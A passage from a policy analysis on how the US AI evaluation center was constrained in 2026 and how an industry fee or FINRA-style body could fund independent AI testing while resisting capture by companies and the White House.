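The center still published some work despite the halt. From July to September it released its assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST also lists later output from the center, including advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and the draft guide to uplift studies. ABC News's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

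Pressure from Congress may have helped. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and another White House official, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish as much as possible. In the letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he particularly praised its public work on Chinese models. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, which is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but the administration may always have intended to exempt Chinese models.

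All three models assessed after the halt were Chinese, and American models appeared only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report names some of the American models. The summary of the Kimi K3 report by UK AISI and CAISI gives only average results for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and doesn't name them. On average, these models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack simulation, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Readers can tell from this that the American models are more dangerous in this respect, but not which company made the most dangerous one.

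This pattern makes the security argument for the halt less convincing. A report on the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could be at least as useful to attackers as a report on a closed American model. The administration could reply that defenders urgently need to know about open models, while an American developer can fix its model after a private warning. That is a fair argument for delaying reports on American models, but not for withholding them permanently.

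It is also unclear how much the public lost from the halt. The center's published work already focused on Chinese models before then. The last reports on particular American models in NIST's list are from the joint tests with Britain in late 2024, under President Biden. The halt may have stopped reports the center was planning, or it may have made an existing practice official.

Britain's AISI and the American center both rely on voluntary access from many of the same companies, yet AISI has published reports on several of their strongest models. The companies' power to withhold models therefore can't fully explain the American center's silence about them. Its smaller staff and different mandate may be part of the reason, but the order to stop came from its own government.

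### Would closeness to the White House help?

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and argued that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office.

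Critics worry that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. This would let companies influence the center by complaining to the president's advisers, who could then pressure the testers. The worry is realistic because business leaders were already involved in the fight over whether to block Mythos and Fable.

Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because independence had not given it much influence. Britain's AISI has more influence, and it has close links to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025.

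AISI's example suggests that an evaluator can advise political leaders and still publish findings that embarrass companies. The American arrangement is riskier because Cairncross, who helped stop the center's reports, would be one of the officials overseeing its leaders. The center also has no permanent director who could object.

There is little sign of extra money so far, and influence is harder to measure. Good evidence of influence would be a decision about a particular model that clearly followed the center's findings, especially if the developer had powerful allies in the White House.

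If Congress passed H.R. 9363, a hostile administration would find it harder to abolish the center. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. Another department might give it more relevant expertise, but its leaders would still answer to the president.

Company fees would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The administration removed a director, halted reports and planned to move officials, all without cutting the center's budget. A fee could pay for more testers and make the center less dependent on Congress for money. But the White House would still control who led the center and what it could publish, unless the law creating the fee also limited those powers.

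## Designing an industry fee for AI evaluation

A government can fund AI testing from taxes or collect money from AI companies in several ways. The funding method probably affects an evaluator's independence more than the size of each payment, because a company that can stop paying has more influence than one that can't.

| Method | Who sets the amount | Who controls spending | What a company gains by withholding or shopping around |
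|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The legislature | The government | Nothing, though it can lobby for cuts |
| Fee per test | The agency, under a law | The agency | A lower bill if it submits fewer models |
| Compulsory levy | A formula in law | The agency, within an approved budget | Little, unless it can leave the group of payers |
| Gifts through a foundation | The donor | The foundation, often with the donor | A threat it can use at any time |
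| Industry-funded body under government supervision | The body's board, sometimes with the supervisor's approval | The board | Little if membership is compulsory, a lot if it is voluntary |

Taxes can cover work that no company would pay for, such as testing a Chinese open-weight model, but legislators may not provide enough money. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850m a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. The American center gets about $10m a year.

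A fee per test would be an unreliable source of income. Suppose the center needed $84m a year, IFP's estimate for a fully equipped one, and raised it by charging developers equal fees for testing fifteen models. The fee would be $5.6m per model. If three releases slipped into the next year, the center would be $16.8m short but still have to pay the same staff.

Charging a fee for each evaluation could distort triage. The evaluator would earn nothing from investigating an incident or building a harder cyber range, and it would have a financial reason to test harmless models whose developers could pay. Developers could reduce their bills by describing a new model as a minor update. A levy avoids most of these problems because the amount a company owes doesn't depend on which tests the evaluator runs.

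### Dividing $84m among five developers

An equal split of $84m among five developers would cost each of them $16.8m a year. The table compares this with a split by revenue, using invented revenue shares. It also shows what happens if the largest developer drops out. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Share of revenue | Equal split | Split by revenue | Voluntary scheme after the largest leaves | Levy reapportioned among the other four |
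|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.8 | 33.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 42.0 |
| 15% | 16.8 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Total | 84.0 | 84.0 | 50.4 | 84.0 |

If the largest company left a voluntary scheme, the evaluator's budget would fall to $50.4m, enough for about 111 of the 185 staff that IFP's estimate implies. The evaluator would know this when writing a critical report. If it thought the report had a 25% chance of making that company leave, and expected to replace half of the lost money, its expected loss would be $4.2m, about the cost of nine employees.

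Under a levy, the largest company can't stop paying just because it dislikes a report. It could still drop out by going bankrupt or giving up frontier models, and the other four would then each pay two-thirds more. A law could soften the increase by basing fees on average revenue over three years, and the evaluator could keep a reserve. But each company would have a reason to lobby over who counts as a frontier developer, because every extra payer lowers its own bill.

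### Proposals modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. The idea of an AI version became popular in 2026. Thomas proposed one in April, and his paper *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Google published a similar plan in June.

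Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants an American standards body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of its "substantial" funding, which would pay for excellent staff and large-scale tests. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

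Hassabis does not specify how companies would split the cost or whether they could stop paying during the voluntary stage. If they could, the new body would be weakest at the start, when companies could withhold their money and their models. It would also consult the companies on its first tests and write its own secret tests only later.

Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by Claims Journal, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The administration had apparently not decided how to fund the regulator or what it would test.

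Hassabis hoped to have his proposed watchdog operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That now looks very unlikely, since Congress has not passed a law to create one.

### What supporters and critics say

The idea of an industry-funded AI tester has support from people who rarely agree. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, while Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Companies want clearer rules after the administration's improvised restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, and politicians may like a tester that costs taxpayers nothing.

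Pay is another reason. Thomas uses about $1m a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, far above normal government salaries. At that salary, $84m would pay for at most 84 engineers, with nothing left for computing. Thomas acknowledges that Congress could let an ordinary agency charge industry and pay such salaries, but thinks it never would. He is probably right about salaries of $1m, but a government can charge industry and pay more than usual without a private body. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, is funded by fees and sets its own pay scale.

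Critics doubt that a body would be strict with the companies that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. These complaints are a reason not to assume that the model works, though they don't show that a government agency would have done better.

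AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the case for starting with voluntary testing but wants a precise plan for making it compulsory. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role and warns against a system that protects a few established companies at the public's expense.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare company-funded evaluation to the credit ratings that bond issuers pay for. They expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as an international authority, and they warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be a major target for spies.

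### Who would control an AI version of FINRA

FINRA protects itself against industry control mainly by giving the public more board seats than industry. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people, with ten seats for industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for the public.

FINRA's board may soon lose its public majority. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement case, in which the SEC found that Nasdaq traders had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argues that the predecessor's sale of Nasdaq removed this conflict, and that professional staff now control enforcement. Even if FINRA is right, an AI law that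 copies its structure should write the public majority into the statute, so that an industry-friendly supervisor can't remove it.

Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats, but each new independent member would need the support of most industry members and most independent ones. He wants members whom companies respect, but the rule would also let the industry reject anyone it expected to be strict.

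His funding plan is stronger. The body would propose a budget for its government supervisor to approve. The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum, each as a percentage of spending on computing. If customers spent $100bn a year, a charge of 0.084% would raise $84m.

This would spread the cost widely and collect something from foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers. But it would not fully separate the payers from the companies being tested, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop their own models, and Amazon, another large seller, has invested heavily in Anthropic.

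Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Only non-industry money would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". Companies would help build shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements that committed funding and guaranteed access to their models, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This is better than an annual gift, but if the agreements were voluntary, an evaluator might still become more cautious as renewal approached.

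### Fees in pending and existing laws

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would charge a compulsory fee but would not use it to pay for government testing. Large frontier developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and pay enough to cover the cost of registration. A developer would count as large if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earned over $50m in the previous three years, and spent at least $1bn on AI development in that time.

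The bill leaves most of the checking to private firms that developers hire. Every large developer would need an annual audit. The biggest, with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months.

Several clauses would limit the resulting conflict of interest. A developer could not make an auditor's pay depend on the result. Verifiers would have to show they were independent of the AI industry and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could order another assessment to check the findings, or revoke a verifier's licence. But a developer could still choose the verifier it expected to be most lenient. Congress could prevent this by having the government assign verifiers, as Gujarat's regulator did with pollution auditors.

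The penalty for not paying the registration fee is $10,000 a day, or $3.65m a year. If Congress used the same penalty for a full testing levy, the largest company in the earlier example could save about $30m a year by refusing to pay. The government would then have to rely on the bill's other powers, which include court orders and apparently fines of up to $1m a day. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

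New York is closer to collecting a fee. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists assessment fees among the developers' obligations. The developers would still test their own models. The Trump administration may challenge the law in court, and the office could lose its fee income if a judge blocked the law.

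Compulsory fees don't guarantee enough money. The companies the department regulates pay for all of its work, yet its superintendent testified that it was underfunded and understaffed and had years-long backlogs when she arrived in 2021 (Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*). New York also spends some of the fees on other programmes, including firefighter training and health tests for newborn babies. A levy for AI testing should therefore go into a fund that the government can use only for that purpose, and the legislature has to let the evaluator spend the money.

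The EPIC Act would instead create a non-profit foundation for NIST that could accept gifts from companies, charities and others. IFP suggests using the foundation for fellowships and ambitious partnerships, while Congress continues to pay for the center's core work. That division is sensible because testing would continue if a donor stopped giving, even if a fellowship had to end. The foundation should probably refuse gifts meant for testing the donor's own models. The bill had not passed when IFP published its estimate in 2026, and it faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

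### Lessons from nuclear, audit and platform fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. After Congress approves the budget, the commission charges by the hour for reviewing particular applications and collects most of the rest through annual fees on licence holders.

In the 2010s several reactors closed, and the remaining owners worried that they would have to split nearly the same agency costs among fewer reactors. In 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for each reactor and stopped charging the industry for some work, including writing rules for advanced reactors. An AI levy could have a similar cap. In the earlier example, the second-largest company's bill jumps to $42m when the largest leaves. With a cap of $30m, taxpayers would cover the other $12m.

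Hourly charges are hard on start-ups, which have to pay for long reviews before they sell anything. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, lowered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants. At fiscal 2025 rates, they pay $148 an hour instead of $318.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, gets most of its money from those companies. They pay in proportion to their stock-market value, and the SEC approves the board's budget. An audit firm can't punish the inspectors by withholding this money, and no single company supplies much of the total because thousands of them pay. Thomas's charge on computing is the closest AI equivalent, but it would depend on far fewer sellers.

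Reliable funding did not prevent leaks from the PCAOB. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired some PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50m penalty in 2019. An AI company could similarly learn an evaluator's secret test questions by hiring its testers. The evaluator could require departing testers to wait before joining a developer, and could replace the most sensitive questions they had seen.

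The EU charges the largest online platforms and search engines for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The European Commission divides the cost largely by number of users, but a company pays no more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, and that others paid too much as a result.

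Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions, but the law required a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament can block. The court did not object to charging a fee. It left the decisions in force for up to 12 months so the Commission could correct the mistake.

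Revenue is a better basis than profit for setting limits on an AI levy. A developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss, so a limit based on profit might exempt the companies whose models need the most testing. The law should also define which revenue counts, especially for companies like Google that sell many other products, because every payer has a reason to challenge the formula.

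### New entrants and open-weight developers

An equal split would be much harder on small companies than a split by revenue. If all covered developers together earned $100bn a year from AI, a new developer earning $500m would owe $420,000 under a revenue formula, or 0.084% of its revenue. An equal fee of $16.8m would be 3.4% of its revenue.

A revenue threshold exempts the smallest developers, but it can create a sudden jump in the levy. If the levy applied to all of a company's revenue once it passed $500m, earning one more dollar could cost the company about $420,000. The government can avoid this by charging only on revenue above the threshold.

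Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. But his standards body would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, and established companies on its board might prefer a definition that suited them. For this reason, Thomas would have the government supervisor set the boundary.

Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers may earn little from them, yet the evaluator may need to test them urgently. In the example above, China's Z.ai would owe about $88,000 if the levy covered all of its $105m in revenue, far less than a thorough evaluation of its models would cost. The United States might not be able to collect even that from a company with few American customers.

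Developers of closed models would therefore pay for tests of their open-weight competitors. They may consider this unfair, but charging open-weight developers the full cost could discourage them from submitting their models. An evaluator also shouldn't skip a dangerous model because nobody will pay for the test.

Thomas proposes a register of open-weight models that the government has tested at public expense. American companies could offer only registered models to customers, and would have to confirm that they had not weakened the safeguards. If a model failed, whoever resubmitted it would pay for the retest. This would work reasonably well for businesses but would not stop someone from downloading a model and running it privately. The register would also need enough testers to prevent a backlog, or small companies might wait months for a cheap model they could otherwise use immediately.

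### Safeguards against capture

A compulsory fee set by formula is probably the most important safeguard. The law should set the rate or the method for calculating it, and another agency could collect the money so that the evaluator never has to negotiate with the companies that pay. Companies could still lobby Congress for a lower rate, or withhold their models unless the law also required access.

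The levy should go into a common pool, like the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors, so that no developer pays for its own test. A pool discourages favouritism towards one company, but it can't stop an evaluator from being too lenient with the whole industry.

A protected amount of tax funding would make the center less dependent on the levy. If taxes paid the $26m that IFP thinks a limited center needs, the levy would have to raise only $58m. The largest company in the example would then pay $23.2m, or 28% of the whole budget instead of 40%. If the levy failed completely, the center could still run basic tests. The law should raise the protected amount each year in line with costs, because the similar rule for drug fees allowed industry's share to keep growing. To provide the initial $26m, Congress would have to more than double the center's current funding.

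Companies should have no role in choosing the evaluator's tests or setting its deadlines. The evaluator will still need technical advice from them, such as how to run a new model properly. It could request this advice in writing, publish it, and give outside researchers the same opportunity to comment. This would be very different from the FDA's 127 sessions with the drug industry. If the evaluator can fine companies, it should not keep the money, because it would then profit from finding violations. FINRA (2026) already accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use.

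Publishing results would let outsiders check whether the evaluator is lenient with the companies that pay it the most. A law could give the evaluator 90 days to publish each report, with dangerous details removed, and require officials to explain any delay to Congress. These rules would make it harder for the White House to repeat its 2026 halt.

Thomas thinks a private board would offer more protection from the White House, because the president couldn't dismiss its members. The PCAOB's history makes this less certain. Congress set it up as a non-profit corporation and made its members hard to remove, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of that protection. The SEC has since pushed out two of its chairs. A court might also treat an AI body as part of the government if Congress created it and gave it the power to keep models off the market.

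Even if the courts didn't interfere with the board, Thomas's plan would let the government supervisor veto new members and reject the budget. His minimum charge would at least prevent the supervisor from cutting off all funding.
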